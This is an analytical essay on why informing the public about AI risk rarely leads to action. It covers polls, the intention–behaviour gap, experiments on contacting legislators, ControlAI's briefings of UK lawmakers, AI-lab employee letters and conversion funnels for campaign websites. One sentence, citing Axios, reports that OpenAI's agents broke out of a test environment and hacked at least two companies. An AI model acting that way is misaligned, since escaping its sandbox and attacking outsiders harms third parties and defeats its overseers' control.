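# From AI risk awareness to action: why informing readers often changes so little, and what helps

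## The gap between knowing about AI risk and acting on it

AI risk covers the harms that artificial intelligence already causes and those it may cause later. These range from lost jobs and teenagers' dependence on chatbots to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, researchers, campaigners and journalists have explained these dangers to the public through informational resources such as articles, websites, videos, books, courses and talks. The people who make and fund these resources usually want not only to inform the public but also to persuade some readers to sign a petition, write to a legislator, join a group or change career. They often include a direct request to do so, known as a "call to action".

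Public concern about AI is already widespread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that same week after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% were opposed. Thirty per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported that 80% of 933 Australians surveyed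 would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

Very few of these people do anything about it in public. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, the director of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, called this failure to turn passive concern into active participation the "mobilization gap". AI campaigners appear to have taken the term from that proposal, though scholars of protest may well have used it earlier. The gap is the difference between how many people are concerned about an issue and how many take part in public action on it. The director mostly cited a lack of such action, with no mass demonstrations, little grassroots pressure on policymakers and few members in advocacy groups. The proposal sought money to study the gap, so the director had some reason to overstate it.

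Other evidence points the same way, but it is thinner than the polling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at search engine data, which at least shows what people do rather than what they tell pollsters. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows "a small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph proves little, but it is typical of the available evidence on whether people act.

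Part of the problem is that surveys rarely ask how people feel about AI or what they do about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and finds that the vast majority concern what people know and believe. The paper warns that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. A funder who reads only polls therefore learns a lot about what people know and believe but little about whether they act on it.

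Opposition to AI data centers is one large exception to the public's general inaction on AI. Over half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called the centers a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and big majorities opposed having one built in their community. Several candidates made the issue central to their campaigns. Voting is a weak test of mobilisation, since most of these people would have voted anyway, but the result is evidence that the public is not entirely passive about AI.

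### Concern and salience

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people think most important. It differs from concern, and polls on AI show a large gap between the two. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. When the same pollsters asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% picked AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 41% for healthcare.

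The arithmetic of the two kinds of question explains much of this. A respondent who rates issues one at a time can be very concerned about all of them, at no cost. A respondent who must choose five has to leave something out, and what gets left out is whatever matters less than groceries. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) gives a useful comparison, because Pew used ratings. Half of Americans said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, and 48% said so about people who want work and cannot find it. On a rating scale, then, AI and unemployment look like equals. On Navigator's ranking, jobs and the economy beat AI by two to one. (The categories do not match exactly, since "jobs and the economy" takes in more than unemployment, but the contrast is too big for that to account for all of it.)

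AI loses when people have to choose between issues, seemingly because most people find it abstract and don't think about it in their daily lives. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, gave that explanation for voters' lack of concern about the American national debt in Rowland (2026), *Poll*, adding that everyone feels price rises at once. Only 13% of voters placed debt and government spending among their top three issues, in a year when the government spent more on interest than on defence. With AI, people seem less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a Gallup finding that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. By contrast, 65% of Americans see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, according to an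 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Much of the worry seems to be on behalf of other people.

Even people who know about a risk, fear it and have a personal stake in it may not see anything they can do, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job. He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

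The public's ranking of AI as an issue is rising fast. In Navigator's surveys, AI was a top-five issue for 7% of Americans in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes. No other issue tested that year grew as much. Trippenbach and his co-authors were right when they wrote in late 2025 that the public placed AI low on its list of problems, but that description is now out of date. The change probably matters more for policy than a few more points in the share of people who are concerned. As Trippenbach and his co-authors argue from the political science literature, insiders and institutions decide policy on issues that the public ranks low, and a popular mandate has little influence. But most people who pick AI from a pollster's list will never write a letter about it.

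### Did worry about loss of control fall?

Two incompatible claims circulate about public concern that humans will lose control of advanced AI. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, concern is "holding steady", with around 60% of the public concerned in various polls. AI safety advocates also repeat the claim that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. People creating resources about AI risk would draw opposite lessons from these claims. If the second is right, years of warnings coincided with a sharp fall in concern and may have helped cause it.

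Both claims lead back to Seismic Foundation. For the 60%, Trippenbach and his co-authors cite two sources, one of which is the survey behind Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Trippenbach and one of his co-authors work at Seismic. Advocates who repeat the fall to 36% also credit it to Seismic. That survey was conducted in June 2025, and a single round of interviews cannot show a fall over two years, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll with its own sample and wording. People usually repeat both claims without saying what question the survey asked.

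The wording could easily account for the whole difference. The following four results from the autumn of 2026 all come from American adults and concern AI getting out of hand in some sense.

| Source | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about the same thing | 38% |
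| The Pulse of NH | High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Someone who treated the first row as the start of a trend and the second as the end would conclude that concern had halved, even though both numbers come from the same people on the same day. We can't tell whether something like this happened with the 67% and the 36% without seeing both questionnaires. The numbers support only the conclusions that a clear majority will express concern about catastrophic AI if the scale has room for mild concern, and that about a third will choose the strongest answer on offer. They don't show which way opinion has moved.

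To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question at least twice, and Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, and in September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Over roughly the same months, another pollster found a steep rise in the share who ranked AI among their top five issues. The events of the summer seem to have made AI a higher priority for people without making many more of them think it harmful. The two pollsters used different samples, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

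### Why more facts seldom produce action

The information-deficit model is the assumption that people fail to act because they lack facts, and that giving them the facts will lead them to act. Hardly anyone defends it by name, but it underlies any resource that devotes forty minutes to the argument for AI risk and one line at the end to what to do. Promoters of AI can make the same assumption. When Noetel asked Australians what stops people from using AI, 57% cited privacy and 32% cited distrust of the companies. Lack of knowledge was not the main barrier, and he concludes that education campaigns about the benefits of AI will not raise adoption.

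Most people already accept what the resources argue about AI risk: they want AI under human control and they want safety standards. This is hard to reconcile with the model. Their agreement may be shallow, and a deeper understanding might move them to act where vague unease does not. Psychologists have tested the more general claim, that deeper understanding changes behaviour, many times.

Psychologists call the difference between what people say they will do and what they do the intention–behaviour gap. The standard evidence is a 2006 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones) by Webb and Sheeran, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* Earlier work had mostly shown that people with strong intentions act more, which leaves open whether the intentions cause the action. Webb and Sheeran therefore included only experiments that randomly assigned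 people to a treatment or a control group and in which the treatment raised intentions, then compared what the two groups did. Across 47 such tests, the treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36.

Those numbers are standardised effect sizes, and since they turn up throughout the literature on persuasion it is worth seeing what they mean. The usual version, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the average of the treated group and the average of the control group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ from one another:

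$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.66 puts the average treated person above about 75% of the control group, and a *d* of 0.36 puts them above about 64%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

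Measured in these units, a little over half of the change in intention carried through to behaviour. This doesn't mean that half of those who intended to act did so. If willingness to write to a legislator follows a bell curve and 5% of people would write without any prompting, a shift of 0.36 would raise that to about 10%, compared with about 16% if the whole shift of 0.66 had carried over. With a starting point of 1%, which is more realistic for a demanding act, a shift of 0.36 gives about 2.5%. That is a large proportional gain, and a resource that achieved it would be worth funding, but more than 97% of readers would still not write.

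Even this overstates the effect of a typical article about AI. Webb and Sheeran excluded every treatment that failed to change intentions, and many of the experiments concerned personal health, where the person who acts also gets the benefit. They also found that intentions mattered less when people had little control over the behaviour, and few people feel in control of AI policy.

Informing people is an even less reliable way to change their behaviour than changing their intentions. *Determinants of Behaviour and Their Efficacy as Targets of Behavioural Change Interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, *Nature Reviews Psychology*, 2024) draws on meta-analyses from many fields to rank the things a programme might try to change by how much behaviour changed as a result. Among individual characteristics, knowledge had the smallest effect, which was close to negligible.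 General skills, general attitudes, beliefs and emotions had somewhat larger effects, skills and attitudes tied to the specific behaviour had larger ones still, and habits had the largest. Among features of people's surroundings, access (whatever makes the behaviour possible or easier) had the largest effect, followed by social support, and legal sanctions had the smallest.

This ranking should be read with caution because it compares averages from different literatures, most of them about health or the environment, and nobody has tested all the approaches against each other on the same people. Knowledge can also rank low and still be necessary, since people don't write to a senator about a bill they have never heard of. Information about smoking does so little partly because smokers already have it. AI is a newer and stranger subject, but polls suggest that the public understands the broad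 conclusion about its risks just as well. The public almost certainly knows very little about the particulars, such as which bill is before which committee and who has a vote on it, so information about those may still help.

### When information is enough

Sometimes people do act on facts alone. In Bangladesh, where many household wells contain arsenic, Madajewicz and colleagues tested wells and told each household the result (*Can Information Alone Change Behavior?*, 2007). Learning that their well was unsafe made households 37 percentage points more likely to switch to another within a year, although those who switched spent far longer fetching water. No one had to pay or organise them. The information concerned their own well, the remedy was obvious, and the family that acted got the whole benefit.

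A clear explanation may be enough when the action is easy, private and plainly in the reader's interest. For example, a parent who learns that a companion chatbot holds romantic conversations with minors can remove it from a child's phone that evening, without waiting for anyone else. In such cases, adding a campaign to the resource could waste effort.

The AI safety movement is a harder case for anyone who doubts that information leads to action, since many of its members joined because they read an argument and found it convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues, who count themselves among the people moved by early warnings, think such readers are unusual in being able to face a message about death and stay effective. That seems right about those who have joined so far, though they advocate a different kind of message and offer no measurements. It also suggests why the information-deficit model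 has lasted in this field, since the people who write the resources are the people on whom information worked. Relying on information may be reasonable for a resource meant to recruit a few dozen researchers. It is less suited to getting a thousand people to write to a legislature, because a letter takes an evening, has the writer's name on it, and wins a benefit that neighbours can enjoy without writing one themselves.

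## Deciding who should act and what they can usefully do

Anyone who wants readers to send a thousand letters to a legislature must first decide which legislature and what the letters should request. Those decisions determine most of what the resource needs to contain. A reader who is going to phone a state legislator needs the name of the bill and the date of the vote. A software engineer who might leave her job to work on AI safety wants to know instead what the work is like and whether anyone would hire her. A resource written for no particular reader tends to omit both kinds of detail and leave readers to choose from a list of everything anyone could do.

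Concerned people often choose ineffective actions. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, note that people who worry about climate change overrate actions that save little carbon and underrate those that save a lot. In their experiment with 1,201 such people, some talked to a chatbot that had figures on carbon savings and knew their circumstances. Their intentions to take the high-impact actions open to them were afterwards about a fifth of a standard deviation stronger than those of people who had searched the web. The chatbot also did better than an ordinary one, but that difference could have been chance. Better knowledge of which actions matter did not explain the gain over web search. The study measured intentions rather than behaviour, but it seems that suggesting an action that fits someone's life can strengthen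 their intention to act in a way that a ranking of actions does not.

AI campaigners don't have a ranking of actions by how much they reduce risk, because AI risk has no unit of measurement like tonnes of carbon emissions. They can at least explain what each action requires and how it is supposed to help.

| Act | Cost to the reader | How it could reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting a lawmaker | Two minutes for a ready-made message, perhaps an evening for an original letter | Changes a vote, or persuades a lawmaker to take a public position |
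| Signing a petition or statement | A minute for most people, more for anyone whose employer may object | Shows politicians and the press who supports a measure |
| Donating | Money | Pays people to lobby, organise or do research |
| Changing career | Years, and often income | Adds a skilled person to research, policy or advocacy |
| Acting inside an AI company | Possibly a job, or shares in the company | Changes what the company does, or tells outsiders what insiders think |
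| Limiting one's own use of AI | Convenience, sometimes pay | Takes revenue from developers |
| Talking to others | Time and some awkwardness | Recruits people to do one of the other things |

### Messages to lawmakers

Contacting a lawmaker is the action with the best evidence, because two experiments have tested whether it changes votes. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, ran the first with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one group (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). Those legislators received about three emails each, according to *Writing your representatives*, a research review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Contacting your legislator*, published in The Conversation, Bergan estimates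 that the emails raised support on the critical votes by 20 percentage points.

Three emails are very few for such a large effect, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be much smaller than 20 points. If half of the 120 legislators received emails and the votes were close, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more in a simple comparison about one time in twenty.

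In 2011 Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole tried again with phone calls, on a Michigan bill that would require every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy (Bergan and Cole 2015, *Call Your Legislator*). They sorted the state's 148 legislators by party, chamber, past votes on bullying and a few other things, so that the randomly drawn groups would be similar. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short account of a boy who had killed himself after some high school students assaulted him, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. The firm immediately connected those who agreed. Some legislators were due to get 22 calls over two weeks, some 33 and some 65, while the control group was due to get none. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

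The legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to vote yes than those who got 22, though *Writing your representatives* points out that the study was too small to detect a difference between the three groups. The finding is only suggestive, but if it holds, a campaign would do better with twenty callers in each of fifty districts than with a thousand callers in one.

Both campaigns took place shortly before a vote on a particular bill, on a subject that few voters were following. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, expects smaller effects on issues that are more prominent and more partisan. Until recently, AI regulation was much like school bullying in this respect. A fifth of Americans now name AI among their top five issues, so the comparison is getting weaker.

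The size of the constituency is another difficulty. A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three emails are one per thousand constituents. A member of the US House of Representatives has roughly 760,000, so the same rate would take about 760 messages. *Talking to Congress*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites more encouraging research in which congressional staff said that fewer than 50 personalised messages could be enough for their office to consider a request. But considering a request falls well short of voting for it, and staff have good reason to tell researchers that constituents matter.

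*Turning Out the Grassroots*, which draws on 21 interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and state legislative staff, is less encouraging about email. Its abstract describes email campaigns as modestly effective under rare conditions, with personal contact by phone or face to face still important. One likely reason is volume. According to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, sending ten thousand emails now costs an interest group about as much as sending a hundred, and staff receive so many duplicates that they have had to find new ways of processing them. Volume was probably not a problem for the three emails that reached each New Hampshire legislator. The safest conclusion is that a message can matter a good deal when a vote is near, the district is small and few other people are writing.

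### Informing people who already hold power

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), took a more direct approach in Britain, mainly by sending its own staff to brief lawmakers and ask for their support. It also gives the public a tool for messaging lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the briefings from their start in late 2024 to mid-May 2025. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A member of Parliament (MP) typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and nobody in the office has time to read about AI.

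The information-deficit model fits these lawmakers rather well, though it does badly with the general public. They lacked knowledge, someone supplied it in 45 minutes, and the act that followed was easy and within their power. García Martínez reports that about one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

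A lawmaker who signs the text accepts outright that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. On extinction, the text only reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, so the signer can point to their opinion. On regulation, the signer can point to the government's existing promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, which the text says Britain should deliver on. This is good drafting, but it also means that a signature commits a lawmaker to less than the phrase "supports our campaign" might suggest.

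By January 2026, about one in two of the UK lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to support the campaign, and ControlAI (2026) counted more than 110 UK supporters. The rise from one in three could reflect a better pitch, more AI in the news, lawmakers feeling more comfortable once colleagues had signed, or a change in how ControlAI counts. There was no control group for any of these rates, and all exclude lawmakers who never agreed to a meeting, who are presumably harder to persuade.

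The most detailed evaluation of ControlAI's campaign so far is by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to Torchbearer Community. That group collaborates with ControlAI and counts some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. They disclose this, and they let ControlAI comment on the draft. They report that the campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and that about 48.5% of previously uncommitted lawmakers signed after a meeting. They also compare the campaign with eight others in Britain.

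| Campaign | Cause | Who signed or joined | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Extinction risk from AI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature | 246 parliamentarians, 192 of them MPs | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
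| Conservative Environment Network | Environment | 80 now, over 130 at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 | About 3 years |
| Results UK | Global poverty | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years |
| Councillor Pledge (Palestine Solidarity Campaign) | Palestine | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months |
| Climate Vote (Greenpeace) | Climate | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |

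lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the set, with about three full-time staff on the work and no contacts at the start. Their conclusion depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Among MPs alone, ControlAI gained about 35 a year. Zero Hour gained the same, with fewer paid lobbyists, and the People's Pledge gained 87. To be fair to ControlAI, a referendum on Europe already had 61% public support when that campaign began, while hardly any legislator anywhere had put their name to a warning about extinction from AI. Reaching an ordinary pace with so strange a subject is an achievement. It is a smaller one than "among the fastest".

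Getting signatures is also far from changing the law. The briefings contributed to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when the comparison appeared. Of the other eight campaigns, the Big Ask has the clearest legal result, the Climate Change Act of 2008, which it achieved with over 100 staff and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers, while ministers propose most of the laws that pass. lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI.

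Lobbying experiments give another reason to wait for votes before declaring success. *Writing your representatives* cites four field experiments in two American state legislatures, in which outreach by professional lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions. But those lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, and most people in lobbying think influence comes from long relationships. ControlAI's signatures show that a short briefing can win a public statement, but nobody yet knows how many signers would vote for a binding law against their party's wishes.

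ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This discouraging rate may be the most useful figure in the comparison for someone building a public resource. Legislators in Bergan's study needed three emails, but they had to vote on a bill anyway and only had to choose a side. That difference is a good argument for timing a request to a vote.

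### People inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies are few, but they know more about the technology than any lawmaker and their employers can't easily replace them. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

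The request specifies in one sentence who should act and what they should do. The signers did not call for a pause, only for the means to slow down later if necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many signed because this modest request didn't require them to agree on how large the danger is or whether the time to act had come. But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, which is more than they had requested.

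It is hard to tell what the statement achieved. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two companies, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in training. Altman would probably have talked about pacing AI development that week even if no one had signed the statement.

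Signed statements about AI risk have one observable use, which is to help lobbyists persuade politicians. García Martínez found that when she told parliamentarians AI could cause extinction, they asked her to prove it. When she showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, they read down the list of names and began to take the subject seriously. A lobbyist can still use the signature of someone with standing as evidence two years later. Resources that ask everyone to sign the same thing overlook that an ordinary reader's signature doesn't have this effect.

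Acting from inside an AI company can be risky. In an earlier letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was presumably safe at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. Reporting a specific danger at work is much riskier, so a resource that encourages engineers to do it should first explain the legal position.

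### Money, careers, conversation and abstention

A donation pays for other people's work, so it is only as well supported by evidence as the work it funds. Three paid staff secured most of ControlAI's British signatures. There is separate, strong evidence that gifts to politicians bring access. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had given to campaigns. Some offices were told that the visitors were donors, and others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often when the office knew the visitors were donors. The study shows that donors gained access, not that they gained influence, and a reader who gives fifty dollars to an AI safety charity does not gain either.

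A career in AI risk is the largest commitment readers can be asked to make, and no experiment tests it. The case for it rests on examples such as ControlAI's only staff member in Canada, who met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. No volunteer could do that in the evenings. But the gain from taking a job is only what someone achieves beyond what the person otherwise hired would have achieved, which may be little for a popular research post. Career programmes and courses try to find the people who would add a lot.

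Organised conversation has done well in randomised trials, although talking to others sounds like the weakest act in the table. Magee describes a trial across 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin that aimed to stop alcohol sales to teenagers. Organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents, who pressed shops, police and event organisers to change their practices. Many did, and sales to young people fell significantly. In a later trial in the Cherokee Nation, in Oklahoma, purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 percentage points. These were long campaigns with dedicated organisers, and the people with power over the problem lived nearby. The closest equivalents for AI are campaigns over a school's chatbot rules or a proposed data center, and a casual conversation about extinction is a much weaker version of the same approach.

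In a survey of 2,055 British adults reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% said they deliberately limited their own use of AI. Their most common reason was privacy and security, and 70% thought it would be hard or impossible to avoid AI altogether. Cutting back may well protect someone's data, but there seems to be no evidence that it slows AI development, and a single customer's subscription is tiny next to what the companies spend. Cutting back appeals to readers because they control it completely, which also makes it an easy substitute for something more useful.

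### Readers who have nothing useful to do

A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that most readers can do nothing worth the trouble, because they don't work at an AI company, can't change career and live in a district where no relevant bill is pending. *Writing your representatives* uses Bergan's results to estimate that 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, or about one chance in 1.9 million per message. That is a very large extrapolation from two small studies, which, as the post notes, cover only one bill in each of two states.

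Whether one chance in 1.9 million justifies two minutes of effort depends on the stakes. For a law that might slightly reduce the danger to millions of people, it could be worth the time, which is also the usual argument for voting. Contacting a politician doesn't take exceptional commitment either. Page, an economist at MIT, cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had done so in the past year.

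Still, the sceptic is often right about many readers. The same message is far more useful in a small state with a vote next week than in a large country with no bill. A resource can admit this and ask only well-placed readers to write, or tell the others that they can wait until there is something specific to write about. Inventing an action just so that every reader has one wastes their effort and may teach them that acting achieves nothing.

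### Awareness as the goal

Some people who make these resources reject the demand for a specific action. They argue that awareness is itself the outcome because it changes what politicians can say. ControlAI says any meaningful action must start with widespread awareness among both decision makers and the public.

The argument relies on common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. A legislator may privately fear advanced AI but keep quiet because she expects colleagues and voters to find the idea absurd. Once the subject is in the newspapers and the polls, she knows that they have heard it too, and speaking is less risky for her. Each politician who speaks makes it easier for the next. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*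 reports a similar point from employees who signed a letter on military AI. They believed officials could play the companies off against each other only while staff didn't know where the others stood.

The British briefings offer some support for this. García Martínez took press cuttings and polls to her meetings as proof that the public cared, and parliamentarians often asked to keep the articles. But ControlAI won more than 110 signatures while, by its own account, most of the public and most decision makers were still unaware of the risks. Mass awareness can't have been necessary to get those signatures, though it may be necessary to pass a law that costs powerful companies money, since such a law needs more support than a statement does.

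Public awareness also doesn't automatically reach politicians. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 American legislators accurate data on their own constituents' opinions. PoliSciData's summary reports that 11% looked at the data in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and that those who looked became no more accurate. Large majorities already tell pollsters they want AI under control, so a video that persuades another ten thousand people changes very little that a politician would notice, though it might change a lot if those people talked about it at public meetings. Awareness is a reasonable goal if a resource's makers can say whose awareness they want to raise and what those people or their representatives will then do that they could not do before. If the makers can't say this, funders have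 little besides view counts to judge the resource by.

### Readers who decline

Some readers will understand both the argument and the request and still decide against acting. A person who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible has no reason to spend an evening writing a letter. Another may fear catastrophe but believe that national rules would hand the lead to a less careful country, and so would think it a mistake to write in favour of them. Even signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had doubts of this kind. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, but someone with the same doubts could reasonably have refused.

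The public divides in the same way. In Quinnipiac's poll, more Americans wanted AI companies to slow down than to stop. If a resource asks for a complete halt, many people who want only a slowdown will do nothing, and a clearer explanation or a shorter form is unlikely to change that. A maker who counts them all as failures will be tempted to frighten them more or tell them less about the policy. Some people may well decline to sign because the policy was fully explained, and they have used the resource properly.

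## Finding the point at which readers stop

A final count of letters sent doesn't distinguish readers who considered the request and declined from those who left before reaching it or gave up halfway through the form. To tell them apart, the maker of a resource has to count how many people reach each step, from first seeing the resource to completing the act. Dividing each count by the one before it gives a conversion rate, the share of people at one step who go on to the next. Marketers call the whole sequence of steps a funnel.

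Scholars of protest have long divided participation into similar steps. Someone who sympathises with a march will attend only if they also hear about it, want to go and are free that day. Organisers need a different remedy depending on which of these conditions isn't met, since a better speech won't help if the person never heard about the march.

### A worked example

Suppose a website about AI risk asks its readers to email a legislator. This example uses invented figures throughout.

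| Step | Conversion rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the site | | 100,000 |
| Reach the request | 40% | 40,000 |
| Click on it | 10% | 4,000 |
| Finish and send the email | 30% | 1,200 |

$$\text{acts} = 100{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 = 1{,}200$$

Because the rates multiply, doubling any number on the right doubles the result. The site would produce 2,400 emails if it had 200,000 visitors, or if the audience stayed the same and 60% of the people who clicked finished.

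These two improvements are likely to cost very different amounts. Suppose, again using invented figures, that advertising brings in visitors at 50 cents each. Another 100,000 visitors would cost $50,000, or about $42 for each extra email. If a developer charged $5,000 to simplify the form, and this doubled the completion rate, each extra email would cost about $4. The simpler form would also keep working the following year, while the site would have to buy more advertising. The $42 estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the second 100,000 visitors are as interested as the first, and a site's keenest readers tend to find it early.

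But the form isn't always the best thing to fix. Completion can't rise above 100%, so improving the form could bring the example to at most 4,000 emails, whereas an audience can grow tenfold. Some audiences are free, for instance when a popular YouTuber happens to like the site. Doubling the completion rate may also be impossible. If people abandon the form because they realise that the legislator will see their name and address, removing two boxes won't bring them back.

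Comparing improvements in percentage points can mislead, because a one-point gain adds the most emails where the rate is lowest. Raising the click rate from 10% to 11% yields 120 more emails. Raising the finishing rate by one point yields 40, and raising the share who reach the request by one point yields 30.

The best step to work on may not be the one where the most people drop out. In the example, 60,000 visitors leave before the request, 36,000 see it and don't click, and only 2,800 click and then give up. But those 2,800 have shown that they want to act. Nobody knows how many of the other 96,000 do, and some of them presumably disagree with the policy.

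The steps also affect one another. A bigger and more alarming button would probably get more clicks, but many of the extra clickers would be just curious and would leave as soon as they saw the form. The finishing rate would fall, and the number of emails sent might hardly change. Anyone who changes one step therefore needs to track the number of completed actions as well as the rate for that step.

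Makers can get most of these counts easily. Web analytics record how far visitors scroll and what they click, and video platforms show how many viewers are still watching when the request comes. The last step is often the hardest to count, because the petition or email form is on someone else's site. Unless that site shares how many people completed the form, the maker knows only how many clicked through to it.

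### Rates from real campaigns

M+R, a consultancy for non-profits, publishes typical rates for non-profits' emails. According to M+R's *Benchmark Yourself* (2025), emails that asked supporters to take a political action had a click-through rate of 2.1% and a response rate of 1.8%, so about 86% of the people who clicked completed the action. Fundraising emails did worse at both steps, with a click-through rate of 0.48% and a page completion rate of 12%, according to M+R's *Email Messaging* (2025). M+R's *Appendix* (2021) defines the page completion rate as the number of people who completed a form divided by the number who clicked on the link to it.

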